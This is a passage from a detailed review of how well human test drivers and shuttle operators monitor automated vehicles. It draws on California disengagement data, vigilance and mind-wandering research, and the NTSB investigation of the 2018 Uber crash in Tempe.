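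These are weak relationships. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that it accounts for:

0.19² = 0.036, or 3.6%

0.11² = 0.012, or 1.2%

A linear trend in mileage therefore explained at most 4% of the variation in reaction times. In the first year's data, each standard deviation of extra mileage went with an average change in reaction time of roughly 0.09 seconds for Google and 0.11 seconds for Mercedes-Benz. These estimates are the correlation multiplied by the standard deviation of reaction times. At 40 mph, a vehicle travels less than two metres in a tenth of a second.

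Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi, two of whom also worked on the Mineta simulator study, examined California data from 2014 to 2017 for effects of trust and experience. They report correlations, apparently for the same kind of trend, of −0.07 for Waymo and 0.30 for Mercedes-Benz, neither statistically significant. They had only 23 data points for Waymo and 15 for Mercedes-Benz, so they could easily have missed a small effect. Still, the Waymo result does not support the idea that its drivers' reactions were slowing down.

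Even if the trend is real, trust is only one possible cause. The mileage is the total for the whole company, so a driver hired in the last month of testing counts as having hundreds of thousands of miles of experience, although they may never have supervised the car before. To show that drivers react more slowly as they gain experience, researchers would need to follow the same people over time.

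Mileage also increases over time, so anything else that changed during testing could produce the same correlation. Engineers may have fixed the most abrupt failures first, redesigned the alerts or moved testing to different roads. Drivers in the takeover experiments took longer to react when they had more time, so slower reactions could mean that the remaining failures were less urgent.

Dixit and colleagues also found that in months when the automation disengaged itself more often per mile, drivers took over more often on their own initiative, with a correlation of 0.73. They took this as further evidence that trust mattered, arguing that automatic disengagements had made drivers less trusting. But poor software would cause both kinds of disengagement even if drivers' trust stayed the same. Google also reported driver-initiated takeovers only when safety had required them, so its count reflects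 the car's mistakes more than drivers' nervousness.

A comparison between the companies suggests that trust doesn't greatly slow drivers' responses to alerts. In the first reporting period, Google's cars went about 1,240 miles between disengagements, roughly 700 times as far as Mercedes-Benz's. If long stretches without trouble made drivers much slower, Google's drivers should have been slower, but the average reaction times were almost identical. This isn't conclusive, because the companies differed in other ways, including their roads and perhaps how they timed drivers.

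Trust may matter more when there is no alert, as in the Swedish test-track experiments, so the California data might not show even a large effect of trust.

### What would have happened without the takeover?

Another way to judge test drivers is by what their interventions prevented. A company can take the recording up to a takeover and simulate the next few seconds with the software still in control. It can rerun its own software, but it has to assume how other road users would have reacted.

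Google simulated what would have happened if the test driver had not taken over in each of the 69 driver-initiated disengagements in its first report. According to Dixit and colleagues, 13 of them (19%) would have ended in a collision. The other 56 were still relevant to safety because, for example, the vehicle misread a traffic light or failed to yield properly to pedestrians or cyclists. The vehicles covered about 424,000 miles, so test drivers prevented roughly one simulated collision every 33,000 miles.

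*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) later covered much more driving, 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, Arizona, nearly all with a trained operator behind the wheel. It reports 18 actual contacts with vehicles, people or objects, and 29 more that simulations predicted would have happened if the operators had not taken over. None of the 47 was likely to cause severe or life-threatening injuries.

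The operators in Phoenix thus prevented one simulated contact about every 210,000 miles, compared with one every 33,000 miles in Google's first report. The roads and simulation methods differed, so the ratio is only a rough guide to how much the software improved. But takeovers that prevented a simulated contact had probably become much rarer.

These results are good evidence that test drivers catch some serious errors, including ones the car doesn't alert them to. Catching such errors is closer to the main purpose of the job than responding quickly to a warning. However, both sets of simulations come from the company that built the car, which also chose the assumptions.

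Nobody can calculate the operators' success rate without knowing how many preventable errors they missed. The 29 prevented contacts make up 62% of all 47, but this isn't the share of dangers that operators caught, because they may not have been able to prevent some of the contacts that did happen. In Google's first reporting period, for instance, seven of its nine collisions were rear-end crashes, and its cars were not at fault in any of the nine. A driver can do little about being hit from behind while waiting at a junction.

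The count of prevented collisions also leaves out collisions that takeovers helped to cause. In 3 of the 12 collisions that Dixit's team listed, the driver had switched off the automation moments earlier. Banerjee and colleagues describe a Waymo car that had decided to yield to a pedestrian but did not stop. The test driver took over as a precaution and had little choice but to brake, and a vehicle changing lanes behind hit the car. Braking for the pedestrian may well have been right, but to work out the net benefit of test drivers, a company would have to simulate takeovers that ended badly as well as those that ended well, as Waymo did after its driver collided with a motorcyclist.

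According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2018), a draft of that year's rules would have required companies to report what type of incident each takeover had prevented. The DMV deleted the requirement before adopting the rules.

### What companies must report now

California no longer requires annual disengagement reports. New rules took effect on 28 April 2026, and companies had to start filing monthly reports on 26 August, according to the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026). A company testing with a driver in the seat must now report:

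- takeovers by the test driver in response to a system failure, with the time, place and cause
- collisions
- miles driven in autonomous mode
- hard braking by the automation on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more, if the vehicle slows by at least 3 metres per second and brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second.

The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which contains the rules, defines a system failure as a malfunction that prevents the automation from reliably doing its part of the driving. Companies must report every takeover in response to such a failure, even if a simulation predicts that nothing bad would have happened. This removes some of their discretion over what to report.

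California's rules define a test driver as someone able to take over "immediately", but they don't require companies to report how quickly their drivers do so. The DMV can ask for more detail about a particular failure, including camera footage and up to 30 seconds of sensor data from before the event. That might help an investigator reconstruct one driver's response, but it won't produce a public record of how test drivers perform.

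Precautionary takeovers no longer count either. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the new rules explains that the old reports mixed routine interventions with real failures and "did not provide meaningful safety insights". That complaint is reasonable if the aim is to judge the vehicle, because a cautious driver could make good software look bad, but the change removes information about the driver. If a driver stops a car that seems to be working normally from pulling out in front of a cyclist, it isn't clear that the company has to report a malfunction, even though test drivers are there to catch this kind of silent error.

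## How often do drivers' minds wander or their eyes go to a phone?

When researchers interrupt people in driving simulators and ask what they were just thinking about, people report thinking about something other than driving roughly 40% to 70% of the time. These people were volunteers driving by hand, so the figures are only a starting point for estimating how often test drivers' minds wander.

Looking at a phone is a separate problem because, unlike mind wandering, it is a choice and a camera can record it. Drivers often don't notice that their minds have wandered.

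### Asking people what they were thinking

*Automatic detection of mind wandering in a simulated driving task* describes mind wandering as a form of "looking without seeing". The two main ways to measure it both rely on what people report. With self-caught reports, participants press a button whenever they notice that their thoughts have drifted, so this method misses episodes they don't notice. With thought probes, participants hear a tone or question at unpredictable moments and say where their attention was just before it. Probes pick up unnoticed episodes, but they also interrupt the task and may make participants slightly more alert.

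Baldwin, Roberts and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting and Quantifying Mind Wandering during Simulated Driving*, studied nine people aged 18 to 29. On each of five days, participants drove a 20-minute stretch of simulated highway, did a dull attention test, and drove back. The road was mostly straight and had no other traffic. At each probe, a tone sounded and drivers pressed a button to say whether they had been thinking about driving and, if not, whether they had been aware that their minds were wandering. The next tone came 30 to 90 seconds after they answered.

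The drivers' minds had wandered at 70% of the probes. They had been aware of it in 65% of those cases, so their minds had wandered without their realising it at roughly a quarter of all probes. Their minds wandered more on the second drive of the day than on the first, but the rate didn't change significantly over the five days.

The 70% is probably high for ordinary driving, because there was almost nothing to look at and Baldwin and colleagues had included the attention test partly to ensure enough mind wandering to study. In *Driving With the Wandering Mind* (2014), Yanko and Spalek gave drivers a little more to do by having them follow another car in a simulator. Drivers' minds wandered about 39% of the time in one experiment (17 drivers) and 42% in another (32 drivers), according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Daydreaming*.

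When their minds were wandering, these drivers took longer to brake for the car in front and for a woman walking towards the road. They also drove faster, and followed more closely when they could choose the gap. The slower braking matters most here, because a test driver doesn't set the speed or the gap while the software is driving.

An observer could easily miss mind wandering. Drivers in Baldwin's study made fewer steering corrections and kept a steadier position in the lane when their minds wandered than when they were concentrating. Their brains also responded less strongly to the probe tone during mind wandering. A daydreaming driver might therefore be less likely to notice a takeover request, although the tone was not an alarm and the drivers did answer it.

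Drivers' minds may wander more on a familiar road, and test drivers often repeat the same loop for weeks. *The effects of route-familiarity and mind wandering on driving behaviour*, Yanko's doctoral thesis, found in experiments that drivers on a familiar route reacted more slowly to a braking car and to pedestrians, even at the same following distance. Yanko attributes this to mind wandering. Repetition also teaches test drivers where the software tends to go wrong, but this helps little with pedestrians, who can step out anywhere.

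### Does automation make minds wander more?

Automation seems to make people's minds wander more after a while. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018), in *Influence of automation on mind wandering frequency in sustained attention*, tested 17 volunteers from ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory where two of the three researchers worked. In one 45-minute session, participants steered a simulated drone around obstacles by choosing left or right. In another, on a different day, an autopilot chose and participants clicked to acknowledge each decision, so their hands were about equally busy in both sessions.

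Participants' minds had wandered at 49% of the probes overall. The rate was higher in the second half of the session than in the first when the autopilot steered the drone, but didn't change significantly when participants steered it themselves. An earlier study by Casner and Schooler had found no significant link between automation and mind wandering, but its 16-minute sessions may have been too short.

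In *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (2018), the same team tested whether people stop paying attention because they trust the machine. Sixteen people supervised two versions of the autopilot for 50 minutes each. One version chose the wrong side at 40% of the obstacles and the other at 7%. Participants trusted the more reliable version more, but their minds wandered to unrelated things just as often with the less reliable one. Across both versions, unrelated thoughts rose from 30% of reports in the first ten minutes to 47% in the last ten.

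Participants could also answer that they were thinking about something related to the task, such as how well they were doing, rather than the task itself. Subtracting those answers leaves only about a third of the probes at which they were fully focused.

This result casts doubt on the idea that a healthy distrust of the software keeps a test driver's mind from wandering, but it doesn't rule it out. Even the better autopilot made five mistakes in 50 minutes, far more than a mature test vehicle would, and Gouraud and colleagues point out that complacency may take longer than one session to develop. Their participants were also novices.

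A wandering mind also doesn't always lead to a missed error. Participants in this experiment still caught about nine in ten of the autopilot's mistakes, helped by an orange circle that appeared on the screen when the drone got too close to an obstacle. A test driver gets no such warning when the automation fails silently.

### Can a camera tell?

People's eyes change slightly when their minds wander. In the second ONERA experiment, participants' pupils averaged 3.75 mm across when they were thinking about unrelated things and 3.93 mm when they were focused. They also blinked about seven times a minute instead of five. How often their eyes moved and how long they rested on one spot didn't differ significantly. Pupils also respond to light, and their size varied from one measurement to another by much more than the 0.18 mm between the two states, so it is hard to see how a camera in a moving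 car could reliably detect mind wandering from these changes.

In a more recent study, *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) took several eye measurements from 12 volunteers as they checked an autopilot's decisions for about 90 minutes. The decisions came 8 to 92 seconds apart. After longer waits, people responded more slowly and looked around the display less. They also looked around less as the session went on, but long waits and time in the session had different effects on blinks, eyelid opening and other measures. A statistical model predicted response times from the eye data better than chance.

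That is promising, but a safety device would need to do much better than chance. The researchers didn't ask people what they were thinking, so some of the slow responses may have had causes other than mind wandering. The longest wait was only a minute and a half, far shorter than the gaps between necessary takeovers on the second Oxfordshire bus route. *The Mind-Wandering Phenomenon While Driving* (Voinea, Gîrbacia and colleagues, 2025) reviews 64 studies and describes research on the extent, causes and remedies of mind wandering at the wheel as still fragmented.

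### Phones and long glances

Several teams have studied phone use and glances by filming people who own or borrow assisted cars in their everyday driving. Morando and colleagues (2021) studied where drivers looked around the time they switched off Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system. According to InsideEVs' summary of the findings, *New Tesla Autopilot Attention Study*, people tended to look away from the road or do things unrelated to driving more often when using such a system than without it. Part of the difference may come from when people choose to use it, since a driver who wants to read a message may wait for a quiet stretch of road and switch Autopilot on first.

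The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has studied how drivers' behavior changes with practice. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* covers a four-week trial of Volvo's Pilot Assist with groups of 10, 10 and 9 people. In two of the groups, drivers using the system were more likely to be handling something distracting, or to have both hands off the wheel, in the last two weeks than in the first two. The third group did these things often from the start.

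Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, filmed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. Autopilot reminds inattentive drivers to respond, and escalates if they don't. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, many drivers quickly learned the timing of these reminders and responded before they escalated, and some used this to continue whatever was distracting them. Over the month, drivers spent more time looking away from the road and set off more first reminders, but they set off fewer serious ones, so a company that counted only the serious ones would have concluded that its drivers were improving.

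These are small groups of ordinary motorists, who did not risk losing a job by picking up a phone. The AAA Foundation's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) adds that most earlier research used the first versions of these systems, in some cases with drivers who were new to the car. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how test drivers behave. But test drivers probably also learn what they can do without triggering the same reminders, because they spend more hours a month with them than most owners do.

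### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle, a modified Volvo with one test driver on board, hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates such crashes, reconstructed the trip from the car's data, a driver-facing camera and the driver's phone records. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is an unusually complete account of a failure to monitor an automated vehicle.

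The test driver was 44 and had worked for Uber for nine months. She had completed at least three weeks of training and driven this 11-mile loop 73 times with the automation on. About 15 minutes before setting off, she took a phone from her backpack and put it at the bottom of the centre console, out of the camera's view. Her streaming account was playing a television show from 9:16 p.m. until after the crash.

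The car was on public roads for about 39 minutes and moving for 31.5 of them. The driver spent 34% of that moving time, nearly 11 minutes, looking down towards the console. On her first pass along the road where the crash later happened, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. At the 45 mph speed limit, a car covers more than 500 metres in that time.

A little over 19 minutes before the crash, the automation warned the driver that it was disengaging. She took manual control three seconds later, logged the event on the car's tablet, and switched the automation back on. It then drove without interruption until the crash. In roughly the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9 seconds.

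| Time before impact | The software | The test driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 s | Drives at 44 mph in the right-hand lane | Looks down |
| 5.6 s | Detects the pedestrian about 107 m ahead, but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", and predicts that she will stay still or move along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 2.6 s | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Still looking down |
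| 1.5 s | Reclassifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 s | Recognises an emergency and begins a one-second pause before acting | Still looking down |
| About 1 s | Still pausing | Looks up |
| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | Disengages when she steers | Steers left, at 39 mph |
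| 0.7 s after impact | Already disengaged | Brakes |

The software never detected that the woman was walking across the road. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her previous locations, and it wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second pause because false alarms could otherwise make the car brake violently. Uber relied on the test driver to act during the pause, but the car gave her no signal that the pause had begun.

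The test driver got no warning of this failure until a fifth of a second before impact. That was too late even for the California test drivers, who took about 0.8 seconds on average to respond to an alert. Uber had also set Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. When Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash, assuming its sensors worked perfectly, its braking system avoided the pedestrian in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

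### Would an attentive driver have stopped?

An attentive driver could probably have avoided hitting the woman. The NTSB estimated that such a driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start to respond, depending on when the driver first saw her. She was in plain view 5.6 seconds before impact, but the car was still in a bend, where drivers don't usually look beyond their own lanes. It came out of the bend 3.9 seconds before impact, about 74 metres from her. The NTSB calculated that a driver who braked as hard as possible within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend would have stopped in time.

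That deadline looks cautious. Police tests indicated that the car could slow down at about 9 metres per second squared. From 44 mph, or 19.7 metres per second, its stopping distance would have been

19.7² / (2 × 9) ≈ 22 metres

and at the NTSB's deadline the car was still nearly 40 metres away. A driver who reacted somewhat later could still have stopped, or slowed enough for the woman to get across.

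An attentive driver might not have prevented the crash in Tempe. A police officer who drove towards a stand-in pedestrian a few nights later could see her from 194 metres, but he was driving at 5 mph and presumably knew what to look for. The Swedish test-track crashes also showed that watching the road isn't always enough, and an attentive driver in Tempe might have waited a second to see whether the car would brake.

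### A distraction that began before the drive

The NTSB named the test driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's inadequate oversight and risk assessment among the contributing factors. It called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". That may be part of the explanation, since she could well have learned to trust the car over 73 earlier trips around the loop. But people also watch television because they are bored or don't expect anyone to check, and we can't tell how much she trusted the car from recordings of where she looked.

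They do show that the distraction was a choice she made early. The phone was in place before she left the garage, and the show was playing a few minutes before the car reached a public road. Loss of vigilance can't explain a distraction that started before there was anything to monitor. Sleepiness is also an unlikely explanation. She had had the chance to sleep for seven hours the night before and had been driving for only about 45 minutes, and the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue. She could also still respond when the car required it, as she had 19 minutes earlier.

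The crash is therefore good evidence that a trained, paid test driver may decide not to monitor the vehicle, even when the company bans phones. Uber had identified 18 test drivers who broke its ban between April 2017 and February 2018.

The Uber trip is poor evidence that attention declines over hours, although people sometimes cite it that way. The trip was too short, and the longest glance came about 15 minutes after the car reached public roads. A test for such a decline would compare how the same drivers looked at the road in the first and fourth hours, over many shifts and with no phone in the car. Uber had cameras facing its drivers, so it could have made at least part of that comparison.

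Investigators could establish all this because phone use leaves records. The test driver told them she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no such use. If she had been daydreaming with her eyes on the road, the camera would have shown a driver who seemed attentive but reacted too late, and investigators would have had only her own account of what she was thinking. Crash reports therefore probably undercount mind-wandering relative to phone use.

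## Do laboratory and simulator findings hold for test drivers on real roads?

Laboratory and simulator findings probably hold only in part for test drivers on real roads. People seem to respond faster in real cars than in simulators, and some professionals keep watch for an hour or more without missing more signals as time passes. But the on-road studies closest to test driving involved very few people, and none measured how many software errors the drivers missed.

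### Is the decrement a product of the laboratory?

In 1987 the human factors researchers Robert Mackie and Jack Adams both discussed the complaint that laboratory studies of vigilance were of little use to people who run real monitoring jobs. A volunteer who watches a clock hand for an hour has nothing at stake and no way to make the task more interesting, so performance might decline because the task is dull.

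Hancock (2013), in *In search of vigilance*, went further and called the vigilance decrement iatrogenic, a medical term for harm caused by treatment. He argued that people required by others to keep watch adapt sensibly to bad conditions by doing less, so he held the designers of the work and its displays responsible.

Hancock blames the decrement on enforced monitoring, and employers enforce monitoring on test drivers just as experimenters do on students. If he is right, test drivers should show the decrement too, even outside the laboratory, and the remedy is to redesign the job. The complaint that laboratory tasks are dull is more reassuring, because watching a city street is much less dull than watching a clock.

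*Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a review that responds to Hancock, argues that many real jobs still need sustained monitoring and that performance also declines outside the laboratory. Its examples are automated driving, surveillance and military monitoring. The review only partly answers Hancock on automated driving, because the clearest evidence that people miss more hazards over time, such as Greenlee's, comes from simulators.

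Sharpe, Cotten and Sivyer (2026), in *The dangers of occupational vigilance*, looked for studies of vigilance in particular occupations and found only twelve, from the armed forces, healthcare, nuclear operations, air traffic control and water safety. Performance got worse within 5 to 15 minutes across these settings. The studies relied heavily on laboratory simulations, in which professionals have the right skills but know that their mistakes can't cause a real accident.

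The review also reports very large effects, often above 0.7 on a measure called partial eta squared. Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, take this to mean that time on task explains most of the variation in performance. That doesn't follow, because of how the measure works:

partial η² = variation due to time / (variation due to time + unexplained variation)

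When researchers test the same people repeatedly, partial eta squared usually leaves out lasting differences between those people. Suppose time accounts for 7 units of variation, differences between people account for 90, and 3 units remain unexplained. Partial eta squared is then 7 / (7 + 3) = 0.7, although time accounts for only 7% of the total variation. A large value can therefore describe a decline that is very consistent but fairly small.

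Their broader argument doesn't depend on this number. They accept that experienced operators can sometimes compensate for the limits on attention, but maintain that those limits are real, particularly when a task is long and passive and the events are rare. Test driving with mature software fits this description fairly well.

### Monitoring at work

Studies of people doing their normal jobs are the best way to settle the question, but there are hardly any. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, count only four before their own, with mixed results:

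- A brief wartime report found that radar operators detected less after 30 minutes when searching for submarines and after 45 minutes when searching for aircraft.
- A later study mixed simulated data into live air traffic and found no decline among 16 radar operators.
- Airport baggage screeners who could work for up to an hour, and take a break when they chose, caught as many fake threats as those who worked for 20 minutes.
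- Among 148 Norwegian radiologists, cancer detections fell by about 5% over the first 100 cases, while false alarms fell by 19%.

Their own study, by far the strongest, covers 360 experts reading mammograms from more than a million women in the English screening programme. The experts found cancers at the same rate over 200 consecutive cases, which took most of them more than two hours. They also got faster, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% at the start of a session to 3.24% at the 200th case.

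The experts seem to have become more reluctant to report a possible cancer, the same change in response criterion that occurs in laboratories. This did little harm here because nearly all the cases they stopped recalling were false alarms. Whether such reluctance is harmful therefore depends on how many borderline cases are real.

These results show that a decline isn't inevitable when professionals do real work, but the results don't transfer easily to test driving. An expert reading a mammogram can keep looking at it until they have decided, and can slow down or stop for a few minutes if they are losing concentration. A test driver has to keep pace with traffic and can't look at the last five seconds again.

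### How test driving differs from a laboratory watch

| | Typical laboratory watch | Test driving | Likely effect on a test driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal rate | One every minute or two | Routine takeovers daily, serious errors perhaps months apart | Less ready for a serious error |
| Clarity | Brief and faint, but always the same | Often obvious in the end, but may take a form the driver has never seen | Easier to see late, harder to recognise early |
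| Stakes | Almost none | Injury, prosecution or the loss of a job | More effort, at least for a while |
| Variety | One repeated display | Changing traffic, weather and passengers | Less boredom, but more to look at besides the software's mistakes |
| Length | Usually an hour or less, once | Several hours a day for months | More fatigue, more skill and stronger habits |

Some of these differences should help test drivers and others should hurt them, so nobody can simply adjust a laboratory result up or down to get a figure for test drivers. Clarity and variety should help. High stakes probably help less than one would hope, judging by the wartime radar operators. The signal rate is the most worrying difference and the hardest to reproduce in a laboratory.

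### Hundreds of hours between serious errors

In 2019 Waymo drove 1.45 million miles in California and reported 110 disengagements, according to Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*. Sixty-one of them involved problems of perception, such as failing to detect an object correctly or misjudging what another road user would do. The average distance between disengagements was

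1,450,000 / 110 ≈ 13,182 miles

Assume that the cars averaged 25 mph. A driver would then supervise for

13,182 / 25 ≈ 527 hours

per reported disengagement. At six hours of supervision a day, that is 88 shifts, or more than four months of full-time work. At an average of 15 mph, which is plausible in a congested city, it would be nearly 880 hours.

If reportable disengagements occur at random at a constant rate, a driver's chance of going t hours without one is e^(−t/527). For a month of 20 six-hour shifts, t is 120, so a driver has about an 80% chance of going the month without one.

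| Task | Average time between signals |
|---|---|
| Greenlee's simulated drive | 38 or 75 seconds |
| Mackworth's clock | 2.5 minutes |
| Reading mammograms in England | About 2.3 hours of reading |
| Supervising a Waymo car in 2019 | About 527 hours |

The mammogram figure comes from Taylor-Phillips and colleagues' data, in which screening found cancer in about one woman in 122 and the experts spent an average of 69 seconds on each woman's images. Reading mammograms presents signals more than 200 times as often as Waymo's cars did, even though people often use it as an example of searching for something rare.

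People in laboratories adjust to how rare signals are, but signals in those experiments are far more frequent than one every 527 hours. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1960s experiment in which signals made up between 2% and 36% of events, so even in the rarest condition one appeared every 100 seconds on average. Extrapolating from 100 seconds to 527 hours is a very large step, and the effect may level off long before that point.

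An experiment can't easily provide the missing data, because observing 50 errors as rare as Waymo's would take about 26,000 hours of supervised driving, or 4,400 six-hour shifts. A company with a large fleet collects that much during normal testing, but a university laboratory is unlikely to.

### Routine takeovers

The 527 hours greatly overstate how long a test driver sits without doing anything. Drivers also take over for roadworks, parked lorries, awkward junctions and passengers' comfort, and companies haven't had to report most of these takeovers. If a driver made one of these routine takeovers every half-hour, in line with what one Oxfordshire driver recalled, there would be about 1,000 of them for every reportable one at Waymo's 2019 rate. This estimate combines figures from two very different vehicles, so it only indicates the scale.

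The count is fuller for an automated shuttle at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, because its operator logged every switch to manual control. Grandhi, Gore and Pulugurtha (2025), in *Mixed-Effects Model to Assess the Effect of Disengagements on Speed*, report 28 switches in December 2023 on one segment of the 2.2-mile route. Another segment had 22 in August, mainly because overgrown plants confused the sensors, and the number fell after the university trimmed them. Switches for reasons like this have little to do with danger, and a test car with better sensors would presumably have fewer of them.

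Routine takeovers make test driving less like a laboratory monitoring task. They break up the monotony and give the driver practice with the controls and recent experience of steering the vehicle. It is less clear whether they help the driver notice a serious error. A driver who takes over at the same roadworks on every lap knows what is coming, so even hundreds of these takeovers give no practice at detecting something unexpected.

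### Simulators and real cars

People seem to take over faster on real roads. *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2017 study by Eriksson and colleagues in which drivers on the road responded faster than drivers in simulators, and two studies in which drivers got faster over repeated rides. *Real-World Evaluation of the Impact of Automated Driving System Technology* (Morales-Alvarez, Marouf and colleagues, 2021) mentions earlier experiments in real cars where drivers needed less than a second, compared with 2 to 3.5 seconds in most other research.

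That would help explain why test drivers in California took only about 0.8 seconds to respond to an alert. But the comparison is rough, because road and simulator studies tend to differ in more than realism. For safety, researchers on real roads usually choose mild situations and warn participants what might happen.

In Morales-Alvarez and colleagues' own experiment, fourteen people sat in a real car as it drove itself down an empty 645-metre straight at 30 or 50 km/h while they did various tasks, some on a phone. When the task was purely visual, they looked up from the phone to the road about every four seconds at the lower speed and every three at the higher one, which suggests that going faster in a real car made them more careful. However, the alert always came 30 seconds after the automation started, so the timing was less like that of test driving than a long simulator drive's would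 be.

A better comparison comes from *Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022), which tested simulator findings in a real car. Simulator studies had found that people drive worse just after automation than after driving by hand, and in some studies longer automation made this worse. Seventeen Volvo employees, none of them test drivers, followed another car around a Swedish test track at up to about 70 km/h in a Wizard-of-Oz vehicle, which seemed automated but had a hidden human driver.

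While the car drove itself, the participants played a game on a tablet. They then got an alert to take over, and five to seven seconds later the car in front moved aside to reveal traffic cones that they had to steer through. Everyone did this first without automation, then after 4.5 and 14 minutes of it, in varying order.

| Average | By hand | After 4.5 minutes | After 14 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
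| Time left before the first cone when steering began | 3.01 s | 3.37 s | 3.19 s |
| Highest speed | 18.0 m/s | 18.9 m/s | 18.9 m/s |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 1.28 m/s² | 1.47 m/s² | 1.57 m/s² |
| Time from the alert to switching off the automation | – | 2.91 s | 3.53 s |

Nobody crashed. Drivers went through the cones slightly faster and less smoothly after automation, but they started steering no later than when driving manually, and if anything earlier. They took longer to switch the automation off after 14 minutes, mostly because four of them didn't hold down the buttons for the required 0.6 seconds and had to try again. This problem with the buttons would probably disappear with practice.

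After-effects were therefore smaller than in simulators, but the track may not be the reason. In many of the simulator studies, the alert and the hazard appeared together. Pipkorn and colleagues gave the alert several seconds earlier, so most drivers had their hands on the wheel before there was anything to avoid. The participants had also practised with the cones, and they had more practice by the time they took over because the manual run always came first. The early alert or the practice could have hidden a real after-effect.

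A test driver facing a silent failure gets neither an early alert nor a rehearsal. The earlier Swedish experiments also used a real car, and 28% of drivers still hit an obstacle that the automation ignored, so being in a real car isn't enough to make drivers respond to a silent failure.

### Eight shuttle operators in Sweden

The closest direct evidence on how professionals monitor an automated vehicle comes from Linköping, where three small shuttles ran on a 3.7 km route through a university campus and a suburb. Ahlström, Weidel and colleagues studied all eight people who supervised the shuttles in *Exploring the operator experience in automated shuttles* (2025). The operators had worked as bus drivers for about 15 years on average and had four days of extra training for the shuttles. They spent 60% of their working days on the shuttles and the rest driving city buses or trams.

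In the first of two studies, in May 2021, the researchers compared the first and last hours of an afternoon shift. The operators wore electrodes and eye-tracking glasses. Every five minutes they rated themselves on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, which runs from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep).

Sleepiness ratings rose by about one point every 50 minutes. Blinks also grew longer and heart rates fell, which suggests growing fatigue. But most operators stayed alert throughout, and the highest rating anyone gave was 7, which means sleepy but not struggling to stay awake.

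Sleepiness clearly did not keep rising at that rate for six hours, which would have added more than seven points and put most operators above the top of the scale. Ratings in the last hour were not significantly different from those in the first. The breaks operators took in between probably explain much of this, but their blinks were slightly longer in the last hour, so they may not have recovered completely. The two hours were also fairly close together, since the first began at 1.30 p.m. at the earliest and the last ended by 6 p.m.

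The operators' gaze was more concerning. For ten stretches of the route, including bus stops, junctions and crossings, Ahlström and colleagues decided in advance where an operator needed to look. They then counted how often the operators failed to look there.

| Direction | Required looks omitted, overall | First hour | Last hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 21% | 21% | 22% |
| Right | 38% | 40% | 36% |
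| Back | 58% | 58% | 57% |

The hourly figures, which average the results for each stretch, barely changed during the shift. If the operators had skipped looks because their vigilance was declining, they should have skipped more in the last hour, so a settled habit is a better explanation. Seven of the eight had worked on the shuttles for over a year, and they may have learned to rely on the vehicle or to look only where they expected trouble.

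This failure differs in kind from the one in most laboratory studies. The operators didn't look even though they were awake, experienced and, by their own account, alert. Nearly all of them would have passed a check for drowsiness.

The test drivers looked at their phones for 3% of the time. The share was about 10% at one bus stop and close to zero in most other places, so they seem to have picked moments they thought were safe. They also used their phones for some work tasks. They spent another 5% of the time looking at the shuttle's display, which showed what it had detected. This helped them anticipate hard braking, but the display can't show a hazard that the shuttle has missed.

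In the second study, the operators wore activity trackers for two months in 2023 and rated their sleepiness before and after each shift. They had slept less than six hours before 27% of shifts, but only about 1% of their ratings were 7 or more. A mathematical model based on their sleep, the time of day and their working hours predicted that level of sleepiness at some point in 4% of shifts. The operators may still have judged their sleepiness correctly, because someone can be sleepy in mid-afternoon and feel better by the end of the day.

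### How far do the shuttle results go?

Other test drivers would probably do worse, for several reasons. The employer chose these operators for their health and dedication, scheduled their work carefully and let them take short breaks when they needed to. Ahlström and colleagues call the results a best-case scenario. The operators in the first study also knew that the glasses were recording where they looked.

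The shuttles averaged only about 13 km/h, or 3.6 metres per second, compared with 18 metres per second at 40 mph. Skipping a look to the side is less dangerous when the vehicle can stop almost at once, and the operators may have taken this into account. They might look around more in a faster vehicle.

The researchers didn't watch the same people driving by hand, which is the main weakness. Experienced bus drivers may skip some of these looks in an ordinary bus too, or rely on peripheral vision, which the glasses can't record. The omissions therefore show only that the operators didn't meet the researchers' standard, not that automation was the reason.

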